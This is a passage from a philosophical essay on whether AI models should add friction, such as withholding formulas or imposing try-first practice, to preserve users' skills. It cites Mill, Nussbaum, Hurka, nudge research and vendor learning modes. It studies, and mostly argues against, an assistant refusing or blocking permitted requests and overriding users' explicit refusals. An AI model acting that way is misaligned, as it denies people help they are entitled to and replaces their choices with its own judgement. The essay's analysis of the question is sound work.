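Better guesses require more information, and information about someone's failing skills is sensitive. To notice that the bookkeeper no longer writes formulas unaided, an assistant has to keep a record of what they ask for and how often. The bookkeeper might not mind the assistant having this record, but would mind if an employer who managed the account could read it before a pay review. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. Someone who asks for help with an invoice spreadsheet probably doesn't expect the request to be used to build a profile of their declining abilities.

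European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and a long history of requests is probably not necessary here. The history shows what the bookkeeper does, but the assistant needs to know what they want. One sentence from the bookkeeper would explain that better than a year of logs, and they would know exactly what they had disclosed. If they prefer not to say, or have switched off the assistant's memory, the assistant has only their request for a formula.

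## Reasons that do not depend on the user's wishes

Some arguments for friction don't require an assistant to know what the user would endorse. One is that people need certain skills to run their own lives. Another is that effort is good for people whether or not they want it. A third is that other people, such as clients and patients, can be hurt when a skill disappears. If these arguments are sound, they apply even to a bookkeeper who has thought it over and never wants to write a formula again.

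### Skills that make choice possible

Respecting people's choices makes sense only if they are able to choose. The *independence argument* starts from there:

1. People should decide for themselves how to live, including what to delegate.
2. Nobody can do this without certain skills, such as judging whether a claim is true.
3. Handing those skills to an assistant for long enough weakens them.
4. So friction that protects those skills protects the user's autonomy, even against the user's present wishes.

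Mill's *On Liberty* contains what looks like a precedent. He argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that they be "free not to be free". He thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, but added that everyday life keeps requiring people to accept some limits on their freedom.

Asking an assistant for a formula is closer to the everyday limits on freedom than to selling oneself into slavery. A slave gives up every later choice in a single act, whereas a bookkeeper who asks for a formula today can still write it tomorrow, though a little less easily. Mill's remedy was milder than the one the independence argument proposes. Voiding a slavery contract lets people leave a master without stopping them from serving one, and Mill thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost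 any contract that isn't about money. The equivalent for an assistant would be to make it easy to stop delegating, for example by explaining its formulas and offering practice whenever the user wants it.

A defender of friction can reply that people lose their judgement gradually, without ever agreeing to give it up. *Who's in Charge?* raises a similar worry, suggesting that people who repeatedly act on false beliefs or on values that aren't theirs can drift into a life that doesn't suit them without noticing. But that worry applies only to skills that people need for their beliefs, values and actions, and the paper offers a way to identify those skills.

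#### Which skills pass the test

*Who's in Charge?* defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill is integral to forming accurate beliefs, making authentic value judgements or acting on their values. The paper's example of a harmless loss is no longer being able to navigate by the stars when one has GPS.

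The table applies this test to some other skills. Only the last row comes from the study.

| Skill | What depends on it | Does losing it disempower? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an answer is credible | Accurate beliefs about almost everything | Yes |
| Working out what matters in a hard decision | Value judgements of one's own | Yes |
| Telling a partner or friend what one means | Actions that fit one's values | Often |
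| Noticing that a bill is wrong | Accurate beliefs about money | Usually |
| Writing a spreadsheet formula | A correct column of figures | No, if the person can get one and check it |
| Navigating by the stars | Knowing where one is | No, with GPS |

The shop owner needs to know who owes money. A formula that misses a part-payment would mislead them, but if they suspect a mistake, they can check by adding up one customer's payments on a calculator. The skill of writing formulas therefore fails the test. A bookkeeper who takes pride in working unaided might object that writing formulas is how they act on their values. That may be true, but then the reason for protecting the skill depends on what the bookkeeper wants, and the independence argument was supposed to hold whatever the user wants.

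The study's rating scale treats help with "low-stakes or technical tasks" as carrying no risk that people will act against their values. The researchers also screened out purely technical exchanges before rating the rest. They therefore assumed that help with formulas is harmless, so the study can't be cited as evidence that it is.

Its findings on other subjects are more useful. The researchers had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations from the Claude website in one week of December 2025. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In some conversations, the user repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 exchanges or more. Some people who sent messages the assistant had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

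These were ratings of single conversations, so they cannot show whether anyone became worse at writing to a partner. The person who regretted a message could presumably have written their own. The study measures what happens to people in a situation rather than what they can still do, so it supports the second premise of the independence argument much better than the third. Cash and colleagues doubt that offloading weakens basic abilities such as attention, which also counts against the third premise.

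One result supports a reason for friction that does not depend on users' wishes. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average. A developer who relied on users' approval to detect this kind of harm would miss it.

Even so, where a skill clearly passes the test, protecting it seldom takes much friction. Someone who asks for a tenth message to their partner needs to tell the assistant what they want to say, or the message will not be theirs. A good assistant would ask them anyway, and answering makes them do the part that matters. If they then want help with the wording, they have lost very little. The same researchers warn that an AI model that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even when this is well meant. Deciding that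 someone ought to be practising spreadsheets would be one such value judgement.

Some writers would add moral skills to the list. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Can Help Us Live More Deliberately* suggests that walking or driving through a crowded city teaches people to adapt to a world that doesn't fit them, and that ethical virtues may "atrophy from disuse" as AI takes such experiences away. Patience and consideration affect so many choices that losing them would easily pass the test, but withholding a formula seems unlikely to preserve them.

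#### Depending on a provider

A person can also lose independence by coming to need something that one company controls. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, like a slave with a kind master. Someone who can no longer work without an assistant is in a similar but much milder position, because its provider can raise the price, change the product or withdraw it. Mill wrote that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot afford the new price.

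If the bookkeeper would need 12 hours to relearn formulas, and each hour is worth £25, a provider without competitors could charge the bookkeeper almost £300 more in the first year than someone who had kept the skill. If another company's assistant can write the same formulas, the provider can't charge much more than that company does. The bookkeeper then depends on having some assistant rather than a particular one. That dependence is weaker, though an employer that allows only one assistant can make it stronger again.

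Friction is an odd remedy here, because the provider would be slowing its users down today so that they suffer less when it raises its prices later. It could instead promise long notice of any change and let users take their files and past conversations elsewhere. Mill thought that someone who encourages another person to rely on them and plan around it takes on new moral obligations to that person. He was writing about personal commitments such as marriage, but the point also fits a company that has encouraged people to hand over their work.

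#### Being able without being made to

The *capability approach*, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, offers a compromise between protecting a skill and protecting a choice. It judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving, who eats just as little but has no choice. Nussbaum concludes that governments should generally secure adults' capabilities and leave them free not to use them, whereas children may have to do things, such as attend school, so that they can choose as adults. On this view, the bookkeeper should have a real chance to stay good at formulas, through free practice and clear explanations, and should be free to ignore it. But some abilities fade without use, so people can't always keep a capability in reserve. Nussbaum accepts that there is more reason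 to promote the use of a capability when many others depend on it, within limits set by respect for choice. That reason plausibly applies to reading, but not to `SUMIFS`.

### Whether effort is good in itself

In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that AI can take away more than people's skills. They argue that people find meaning in work partly because it is hard, so an assistant that removes the effort also removes some of the meaning. They compare a hiker with a chairlift passenger: both can reach the same summit, but only the hiker has achieved much. If they are right, the bookkeeper who pastes in formulas loses some of the meaning in the work, even if they never need to write a formula again.

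Zohar and colleagues cite experiments in which people found objectively meaningless tasks more purposeful when researchers added friction. In other research they describe, people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished text written by AI. People also say they prefer ease but rate lives of effortful engagement as more desirable and morally better. Zohar and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which moderate friction adds meaning but too much overwhelms people.

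These findings are about how work feels to people. Making a pointless task harder can make it feel purposeful, but it is still pointless, just as the embarrassing initiation in Aronson and Mills's experiment did not make the discussion afterwards any less dull. The feeling can be worth having, but it is a weak reason to tell someone that their Sunday evening would have been better spent on a formula.

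Zohar and colleagues ask whether their argument "proves too much", since washing machines and spellcheckers also reduce effort. They reply that AI takes over intellectual and creative work rather than physical work, and that it removes nearly all the effort, including the part that does people good. Both replies are convincing for a novel or a love letter. But plenty of intellectual work is tedious, and doing the shop owner's invoices is much more like doing laundry than like writing a novel.

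They also make an exception for people later in life who have already learned to persevere and to find meaning in their work. They say these people can use AI "as a supplement rather than a substitute", while younger learners most need to struggle first. An experienced bookkeeper falls under the exception. It is less clear whether a trainee accountant does, because an adult who is new to accounting may already know how to persevere.

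#### Difficulty and achievement

Philosophers have tried to explain why difficulty could be valuable apart from how it feels. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises her theory that an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that leads to some product. The product need not be worth anything. Standing on top of Everest is no use to anyone, but climbing it is an achievement because it is difficult, and reaching the summit by helicopter hardly is. For the same reason, tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm.

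Bradford explains the value of difficulty through *perfectionism*, the theory that a good life consists of developing and using characteristically human capacities. Reason is the usual example, and she adds the will, which people exercise whenever they make an effort. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the idea's appeal by comparing writing a dissertation with swallowing a magic pill that gives the same knowledge, since most people would think that someone who took the pill had missed something valuable.

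Bradford's theory that difficulty is good gives people a reason to put effort into something, but it leaves open what. She accepts that washing clothes by hand would be an achievement, and points out that people bake their own bread and brew their own beer for much the same reason. But they have stronger reasons to do other things, many of which are also difficult, such as raising children or building a career. By her standards, a shop owner who hands the invoices to an AI assistant and spends the evening with a difficult teenager has lost nothing.

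Thomas Hurka measures difficulty in more detail in his half of *Games and the Good*, an exchange with Tasioulas. He offers an admittedly artificial way of scoring achievements, in which each goal a person reaches counts as one unit, plus one for every smaller goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose someone reaches a main goal through two steps, each of which has two steps of its own. The main goal scores 7, the two middle steps 3 each and the four lowest steps 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would score only 7.

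Writing the invoice formula might have this structure, with steps such as finding the matching payments and subtracting their total. Asking an assistant and pasting in the reply has one step and one goal, so it scores 3. Friction that made the user write the formula would raise the score by 14. But if the user completed every smaller step and then gave up before the formula worked, the main goal would not count and the score would be 10. Hurka also allows that goals reached by repeating the same kind of step may have little value, which would apply to the fifth similar formula of the week. The formula is a small step towards keeping the shop open, a much larger goal that also needs the owner's time.

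#### Chosen and imposed effort

Hurka starts from Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept rules against it because they want to play golf. The definition excludes a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine. His work is just as hard, but he would rather avoid the difficulty.

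Hurka finds value in both the difficulty of a good game played for its own sake and the player's love of that difficulty. The farmer's work has the first but not the second, and so does the work of a user who has to write a formula because an assistant won't. The user is worse placed than the farmer, who has no machine, because the user is kept from using one that is available. Imposed effort might therefore keep some of the value of chosen effort, but it loses the part that depends on wanting to do it. John Tasioulas argues in the other half of *Games and the Good* that play, not achievement, is the main good in games. If he is right, imposed effort loses more, because it is hard to play when you are made to do something.

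On Bradford's theory, the user's resentment matters less, since a resentful person still exercises their will. But the theory has strange consequences. In one of Bradford's examples, Smith and Jones write equally good novels, but Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog while writing his. Bradford considers Jones's novel the greater achievement. Even someone who agrees would not think it kind to impose such losses on a writer.

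In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2018) objects that Bradford treats all difficulty alike. She adapts Virginia Woolf's story of two equally gifted siblings, William and Judith. William goes to school and spends his days writing and revising. Judith has housework, a forced marriage and scraps of paper, and her sonnets are mediocre. Even if they try equally hard, William's difficulty comes from writing poetry, while much of Judith's comes from the obstacles that keep her from writing. Overcoming those obstacles is impressive, but it takes effort that could have gone into poems she never writes.

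Hirji's distinction applies to friction. Trying to write a formula before getting help is difficult in the same way that writing formulas is difficult. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required users to hold down four keys to read a reply, which is an obstacle like Judith's. Even trying first can be such an obstacle for a person who is busy with something else they find difficult and worthwhile, and who just wants the formula done.

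Hirji also doubts that achievements have to be hard for the person at the time. A violinist who plays a very difficult piece with ease, after months of practice, has achieved more than one who struggles through it. Similarly, the bookkeeper was at their best when they could write formulas from memory without straining. *The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value* keeps difficulty but measures it by how hard other people would have to work to compete. On that account, slowing the bookkeeper down would not add to the achievement, because it would not make the formula harder for anyone else.

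#### A company's view of the good life

Many thoughtful people reject perfectionism, even if it is true. Some think a good life is one that is enjoyable or in which people get what they want. Hurka contrasts his view with Aristotle's, which ranked contemplation above activities that aim at a further result. An assistant that made people work for their own good would take a side in this dispute on behalf of everyone who used it.

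Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin argued that governments should not justify their policies by contested ideals of how to live. That restriction doesn't carry over directly to companies. A climbing club may refuse to install a lift, and a publisher may print only difficult books, because people who dislike this can go elsewhere. A company could likewise sell an assistant that always makes people try first, as long as it told them so. The objection applies when a company builds such an ideal into a general-purpose product, because users haven't chosen the ideal and may be using the product because their employer does.

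Mill opposed limiting the number of beer houses to make alcohol harder to get, a measure close to friction. He objected that it inconvenienced everyone because some would abuse the convenience, and that it treated working people as children. When conduct concerns only the person themselves, he thought others could advise, instruct, persuade or keep away. A company that believes in the value of effort can likewise explain its reasons and offer a learning mode. Users who are convinced can then choose the harder way for the sake of the difficulty, which is how Hurka thinks the effort gains its additional value.

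An assistant built for speed also reflects an ideal, efficiency, but it lets people choose whether to do things themselves. Someone who prefers to write their own letters still can, whereas someone who wants an evening off can't opt out of compulsory friction.

### Other people's interests

Suppose the bookkeeper's formula misses a part-payment, and a customer who has paid in full gets a letter demanding the rest. The bookkeeper can hardly answer that it was up to them what to be good at. Mill thought people should be free to do as they like in their own affairs but not in acting for somebody else. The argument from other people's interests runs as follows:

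1. Some people's mistakes fall on others who rely on them, such as clients, patients and colleagues.
2. Avoiding or catching those mistakes takes skills that fade when an assistant does all the work.
3. Friction makes people use those skills, and so preserves them.
4. So it can be right to require friction even of someone who has considered it and refused.

Friction meant to protect people other than the user is not paternalistic, so its justification depends less on the user's wishes and more on the consequences. The risk to other people must be serious enough, there must be evidence that friction reduces it, and there must be no less burdensome way of reducing it. Jury service is similar. Mill praised it for exercising jurors' judgement, but few people would accept compulsory jury service if its only purpose were to educate the jurors. The defendant's claim to a fair trial justifies compelling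 them.

The third premise is the weakest, because friction can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. A nurse who has to attempt a dose calculation before seeing the answer may keep the skill, but the patient has to wait. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that doctors find fewer growths without the software once they are used to it. Regularly making them work without it might preserve their skill in case it fails, but the patients they examined that way would not benefit from the software. If doctors looked first and then used the software, those patients would still benefit from it, but examinations would take longer.

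An assistant can often protect other people by prompting the user to check the work, without making them learn to do it unaided. When a bookkeeper asks for a formula, for example, the assistant can suggest a test that takes a minute to run. Friction meant to prevent a mistake is much easier to justify than friction meant to preserve a skill. The user's skill matters for protecting others only in work where people learn to check results partly by doing the work themselves.

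#### A public that can check the machines

Reliance on AI can also affect the public at large. Mill warned that if a government bureaucracy absorbed all the able people in a country, the public outside it would be "ill-qualified, for want of practical experience, to criticise or check" what it did. A society that relied on AI for its accounts, diagnoses and legal drafting could be in the same position if nobody could tell when the output was wrong. No individual has much reason to prevent this, because a bookkeeper who keeps up a skill puts in all the time and effort, while everyone shares the benefit.

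Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that governing AI requires designed friction, because human oversight is meaningless if the overseers merely accept what a system tells them. They propose having several AI systems argue in front of the user, one as devil's advocate, so that the user has to weigh the conflicting reasons and decide. They accept that minimising effort is sensible for low-stakes information searches and worry mainly about high-stakes work such as cybersecurity.

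To show how neglected the problem is, Xu and colleagues had a language model classify 1,223 research papers. In early 2026, 67.3% favoured making AI easier to use, and 13.1% defended people's independent judgement, down from 19.1% in 2025. These figures don't show whether anyone has lost the ability to check AI. The proposal is also untested. Xu and colleagues note that people whose eyes move more between conflicting arguments may be analysing them or may just be confused, and they want to also measure pupils and brain activity to tell the two apart. Weighing two machines' arguments also may not preserve people's skill at doing the work themselves.

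The need for checkers also doesn't mean everybody has to be one. A town with 200 bookkeepers may need a dozen who can reconcile a set of accounts from scratch, and it could train and pay that dozen. Friction in a general-purpose assistant would instead burden everyone who asks for a formula, including people who will never check anyone's accounts.

#### Who should decide

An assistant is badly placed to act on this argument because it often can't tell whether the person asking is a surgeon or a novelist writing about one. Professions and employers know who does the work, what can go wrong and who would suffer. They can also protect skills in ways an assistant can't. Airline pilots, for example, take regular checks in simulators, where mistakes harm nobody and practice doesn't delay passengers. An accountancy body could test its members without AI every few years and let them use it in between.

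Modern licensing goes further than Mill would have allowed. He favoured voluntary public examinations for anyone who wanted to prove their knowledge, but thought it too dangerous to let governments exclude people from a profession for failing them. Voluntary certificates might be enough for bookkeeping, where a client who cares could look for someone who has one. They are less reassuring for surgery, since a patient who arrives unconscious can't compare certificates.

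Employers can act sooner than professions. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Professor Gosline, who studies bias in how people work with AI, argues that organisations should decide when staff must stop and think. She points out that people are poor judges of how much they gain from AI, and that "you can't rely on individuals to safeguard against these biases". She adds that people soon get used to any friction, so organisations have to keep changing it. Staff have at least agreed to work under their employer's rules, and the employer usually answers to the client when something goes wrong. But an employer can also use clients as an excuse. A firm that requires unaided first drafts without extending its deadlines makes its staff work later and does little for its clients.

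Some people act for others outside any profession or job, such as a woman working out her father's insulin dose at home. No employer or professional body has set rules for her, so the assistant's default matters more. If she mentions the insulin, the assistant has good reason to ask for the figures again, show its working and tell her to confirm the dose with a pharmacist or nurse. It has no good reason to make her try the calculation first for practice, because a mistake could lead to her father getting the wrong dose.

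## Asking, informing, defaults and imposing compared

Friction that protects a skill can be as light as a sentence the user may skip. If the assistant guesses wrongly about what the user wants, that sentence does far less harm than a refusal. Suppose the bookkeeper asks again for the formula that shows what each customer owes. The table lists seven ways an assistant could respond, starting with those that leave the bookkeeper the most control.

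| Response | What the bookkeeper gets | What someone else has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The formula | Nothing |
| Comply and explain | The formula, and a line on why a lookup would miss part-payments | To add a line |
| Inform | The formula, and a note that it is the twentieth of its kind this month | That the pattern is worth mentioning |
| Ask once | A question: the finished formula, or help writing it? | That the choice is worth a moment |
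| Remember a standing preference | Whatever the bookkeeper chose before | That the old answer still holds |
| Try-first default with a one-step exit | An invitation to try, and the formula if they type "just the formula" | What happens unless they object |
| Imposed friction without exit | An invitation to try, and no formula until they do | That they will practise |

The approaches are ordered by how much control they leave the user, not by how much effort they require. An hour of exercises is entirely the bookkeeper's choice if they asked for it, but they have no say over a ten-second wait they can't skip. A remembered preference comes after a question because the assistant applies an old answer without checking it. Someone who asked for hints before a spring exam may still get them in autumn with a client waiting. With a remembered preference, though, the bookkeeper's own answer still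 decides whether they practise. Under a try-first default, the developer decides unless the bookkeeper objects, and under imposed friction, objecting makes no difference.

### Nudges, boosts and self-binding

The try-first default is a *nudge*, as defined in Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is an easily avoided way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or much changing their financial incentives. A well-known example is a pension scheme that enrols new employees unless they opt out. Far more people save than in schemes they have to join, but many stay at the contribution rate the employer set, even if it suits them badly.

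A request to try first is a nudge if the user can skip it by typing "just the formula." If the bookkeeper has to argue for the formula over four messages, the request is what Thaler later called *sludge*, friction that makes it hard for people to get what they came for.

In 2017 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with *boosts*, which improve people's ability to make their own choices. For example, a boost might teach people to turn a confusing percentage about a medical test into a count of patients. A nudge changes the surroundings, so its effect usually ends when someone removes it, whereas people can keep using a method they learned from a boost. A boost also needs the person's cooperation, because they have to try the method to learn it.

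An explanation under the formula is a boost for a user who reads it. So is a message about how someone has been using the assistant, like the one Maier and colleagues tested, if it gives information and lets them decide what to do with it. A message saying that other bookkeepers ask for fewer answers would be closer to a nudge, because it appeals to the wish to fit in. The try-first default is a nudge, but it succeeds only if it also works as a boost, because the skill has to last after the default is gone. The default can't make the bookkeeper think about what goes in the cell it leaves empty.

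Asking the user a single question doesn't push them toward an answer or teach them anything. Sunstein calls this *active choosing* and points out that making people choose imposes on those who would rather not. The shop owner is probably one of them. If the assistant asks once and remembers the answer, the imposition lasts only a few seconds.

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of *self-binding* in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People bind themselves when they act now to make themselves more likely to carry out a plan they expect to be tempted to drop. Elster required that the act set something going in the outside world. A firm resolution to stop smoking doesn't count, but handing the cigarettes to a friend does. Under this requirement, a standing instruction to "make me try first" binds the trainee only weakly if one message cancels it.

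In a later book, Elster distinguished constraints that people choose because of their benefits from constraints that only happen to benefit them. He also came to doubt his earlier view that a constitution is a society binding itself, since the people who write one are often binding others. A developer who makes users practise for their own good is also binding others, even if the users benefit.

People who can bind themselves may still do it badly. In a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, one class of professionals on an MIT course set their own binding deadlines for three papers, while another class was given evenly spaced ones. Most of those who could choose set deadlines before the end of term, although an early deadline could only lose them marks. The class with imposed deadlines still got better grades. In a later field experiment by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman, students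 also wanted to set themselves deadlines, but these did not seem to raise the share of tasks they finished. Ariely and Wertenbroch's result gives some support to imposing friction. But the professionals had enrolled on a course whose teacher knew what the papers were for, and an assistant asked for a formula seldom knows what it is for.

### Learning modes that users switch on

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes, which let users ask for friction and so consent to it.

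OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it uses questions, hints and quizzes instead of outright answers and adjusts the level to the user's replies and earlier chats. OpenAI built the mode by writing instructions to the model with teachers and scientists. It chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly, even though it knew this would lead to some inconsistent behaviour.

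When a user asks for the answer, ChatGPT's study mode reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But the user can switch the mode off mid-conversation and ask again. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, explains that users start the mode by typing "@study" or choosing Study from a menu, and leave it by deleting the Study icon from the message box. It also warns that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer anyway.

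Two groups of users may find study mode harder to leave. Parents can schedule "study hours" during which a linked teenager's new conversations start in study mode. Administrators of some university accounts can require it for ordinary conversations, which removes the option to choose it, though the requirement doesn't cover Projects or custom versions of ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI said it planned to train study mode's behaviour directly into its main models. If those models then held back answers from people who had never chosen study mode, that behaviour would have become a default.

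Google launched Guided Learning in its Gemini assistant a week after study mode. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) describes a mode that breaks problems into steps and asks open-ended questions, with diagrams, videos and quizzes. Learners had told Google that they wanted to get from quick answers to deep understanding but didn't always know how. Users turn the mode on with a toggle in the box where they type, according to Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*.

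Anthropic had moved first, in April 2025, with a Learning mode for universities. *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives "How would you approach this problem?" as a typical reply. Anthropic later opened the mode to everyone as one of several styles in a menu, and users could turn it off at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. The mode has since become harder to find. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that the styles menu is disappearing, and that a user has to open the skills settings, browse a directory, search for "Learning", install it and activate it in a conversation. Users can also describe the behaviour they want in their standing instructions to Claude.

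Anthropic offers a more demanding version in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In the Learning style, Claude writes the routine code itself but leaves a few lines for the user when it reaches a design decision, such as how to handle errors. It marks the place in the file, explains what to consider, and stops. Once the user reports that the lines are done, it adds one comment on them and continues. This resembles what janswist first thought Cursor was doing to him, except that Claude Code users choose the style themselves and can turn it off with a one-line command. Leaving design decisions to the user is also sensible, since routine code teaches an experienced programmer little.

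### Uptake and effect

A mode that users have to choose may reach few of them. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) notes that voluntary take-up of new tools and programmes often stays around 5%. Take-up is higher among students whose institutions give them a tool. In *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026), 60.8% of 11,406 students used the AI tutor available to them at least once, but those who did had a median of five sessions, and the number of users fell after the early weeks of the semester. A case study that Apolitical, a network for public servants, produced with AI help reports that 7,700 Estonian pupils had activated accounts on a national learning app by March 2026, and just under half used it each week.

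Working adults usually have no institution to introduce them to a learning mode, and AFP reported that the new modes are still aimed mostly at students. But people can practise without one. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) counts up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test what they know, including requests for more practice. The figure doesn't separate study mode from other use, but it does show that very many people ask for practice when they want it. That is a reason for developers to be cautious about treating a plain request for an answer as a hidden wish to learn.

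The main trials of the modes come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI randomly assigned more than 300 college students to revise with one of two versions of study mode or with ordinary online resources and no AI. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, while in neuroscience the difference could have been due to chance. No group used plain ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether holding back answers helped. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not yet published long-term results.

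Google's trial ran in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. Teachers in half the classes used Guided Learning for about two lessons a week over eight weeks. Their pupils improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Pupils who began with stronger mathematics gained more. About 69% reached the 12 hours Google had requested, far above the usual take-up. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations.

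These results are encouraging for friction used alongside a teacher. The teachers set the goals, had pupils work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, and Google and Fab AI themselves call the teachers' contribution essential. The control classes had ordinary lessons, so this trial doesn't compare guided answers with direct ones either.

Calling a chatbot a tutor doesn't change what students want from it, and those who mainly want to finish a task often ignore or avoid its guidance. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), which used GPT-5 to analyse student conversations turn by turn, 49.0% ignored the guidance, 20.8% reworded their requests to avoid it and 18.3% asked directly for answers. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) attributes such variation to the student's situation, including whether they want to master the material or get it done, how much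 they already know and what is at stake.

Imposing friction also doesn't stop users from leaving. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), a programming study with 132 students, 15% said they had used another chatbot during the experiment. The share was highest, at 23%, for an assistant that asked guiding questions and had the full context of the problem, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. There was a clearer difference in how many messages students sent. They averaged 11.1 per problem with an assistant that asked guiding questions without seeing the problem, compared with 4.1 to 5.1 for the other versions. A general-purpose assistant usually has less information about the user's task than a course tutor does, so friction from it is likely to take users more effort.

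Guidance on how to use AI may improve learning without withholding any help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomised trials, includes one in which guided AI use raised scores on an unaided test by 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for unguided use. This is a single trial with a very large effect, so it needs repeating, but it is consistent with the case for boosts.

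### A calculation with invented numbers

The choice between complying, asking and imposing friction depends partly on how many users would gain from the friction. A small model illustrates this with entirely invented numbers, whose units only measure how much better or worse off a user is.

- *p* is the chance that a user would want the practice, in the sense of approving of it on reflection.
- *b* = 30 is the benefit of the practice to such a user.
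- *c* = 10 is the cost of the practice to anyone else.
- *k* = 1 is the cost of answering a question.
- *s* = 0.5 is the share of those who would benefit who say yes when the assistant asks.

The model sets the value of complying at 0. Imposing a practice benefits the share *p* of users who would want it and burdens everyone else, so its average value per user is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, where *b* is the benefit and *c* is the burden. If a share *s* of the users who would want the practice say yes when asked, asking has an average value of *spb* − *k*, where *k* is the burden the question puts on every user. This assumes that everyone who wouldn't want the practice says no.

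| Chance that the user would want the practice | Comply | Ask | Impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 | −8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 11 | 22 |

Asking beats complying when *p* is above *k*/(*sb*), or about 0.07. Imposing beats complying only when *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), which is 0.25, and it beats asking only above 0.36. So a developer who knows very little about users, and thinks perhaps one in five would want the practice, should ask. If nearly all users are like the shop owner, complying is better than asking.

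These thresholds depend considerably on the assumptions. A benefit of 30 is generous for one formula. If it were 5, imposing would beat complying only above 0.67.

#### The people who would benefit but say no

At *p* = 0.8, imposing is worth 11 more per user than asking. Of 100 users, 80 would benefit, but only 40 of them say yes if the assistant asks. Imposing also reaches the other 40, which adds 1,200. It loses 200 on the 20 users who don't want the practice and gains 100 because nobody has to answer the question. The net gain is 1,100, and nearly all of it depends on the 40 people who would benefit but say no. If everyone who would benefit said yes, asking would be worth 23 per user and imposing 22.

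The assistant can't pick out those 40 from the 60 people who said no, because their answers look the same. Someone who followed the sum would make all 60 practise. With these numbers, overriding an explicit refusal is better whenever *p* is above 0.4, which makes asking pointless.

It also matters why people say no. The bookkeeper may have a client on the phone, in which case the practice isn't worth 30 today and the model has overstated the benefit. Or they may already plan to practise at the weekend. Only someone who refuses because the effort is immediate and the benefit distant, and who would regret refusing, counts as a person who would benefit but says no. The case for imposing depends mostly on there being many such people among an assistant's users, and nobody has measured how common they are.

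Asking a better question can reach some of them without overriding anyone's choice. If a clear sentence about what the practice involves raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.8, imposing would be better than asking only if *p* were above 0.56.

#### What the sum leaves out

The model includes time and skill but leaves out the wrong, if there is one, of overriding people on matters that are theirs to decide, such as which tasks to delegate. Suppose each overridden refusal counts as a loss of 20. At *p* = 0.8, imposing overrides 60 of every 100 people, an average loss of 12 per user. This lowers the value of imposing from 22 to 10, slightly below asking.

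Many philosophers would object to weighing the wrong of overriding someone's will against the benefits. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient who has refused surgery wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, and a greater success wouldn't make it permissible. Withholding a formula from a user is a much smaller matter, so it may be reasonable to weigh it. But whoever does the weighing has to say how much the user's refusal counts, and giving it no weight is also a judgment.

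#### Adding an easy exit

The same terms apply to a try-first default. Suppose that leaving it counts as a loss of 1, the same as a question, and that 70% of those who would benefit stay, because some people who would have said no to a question go along with a default. If everyone else leaves, the default is worth about 3.3 at *p* = 0.2 and 16.4 at *p* = 0.8, better than asking in both cases.

But inertia can also keep people in the practice who wouldn't benefit from it. If half of those who don't want the practice stay because they don't notice they can opt out or feel awkward doing so, the value at *p* = 0.2 falls to about −0.3, making the default worse than writing the formula. Whether a try-first default is worth having therefore depends heavily on how clearly the assistant tells users they can opt out.

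### Conditions for justified friction

The calculation and the objections to paternalism point to six conditions that unrequested friction for the user's own sake should meet:

- **Evidence of this user's aim.** A guess about users in general rarely gets *p* high enough, and it can't answer a user who wants something else.
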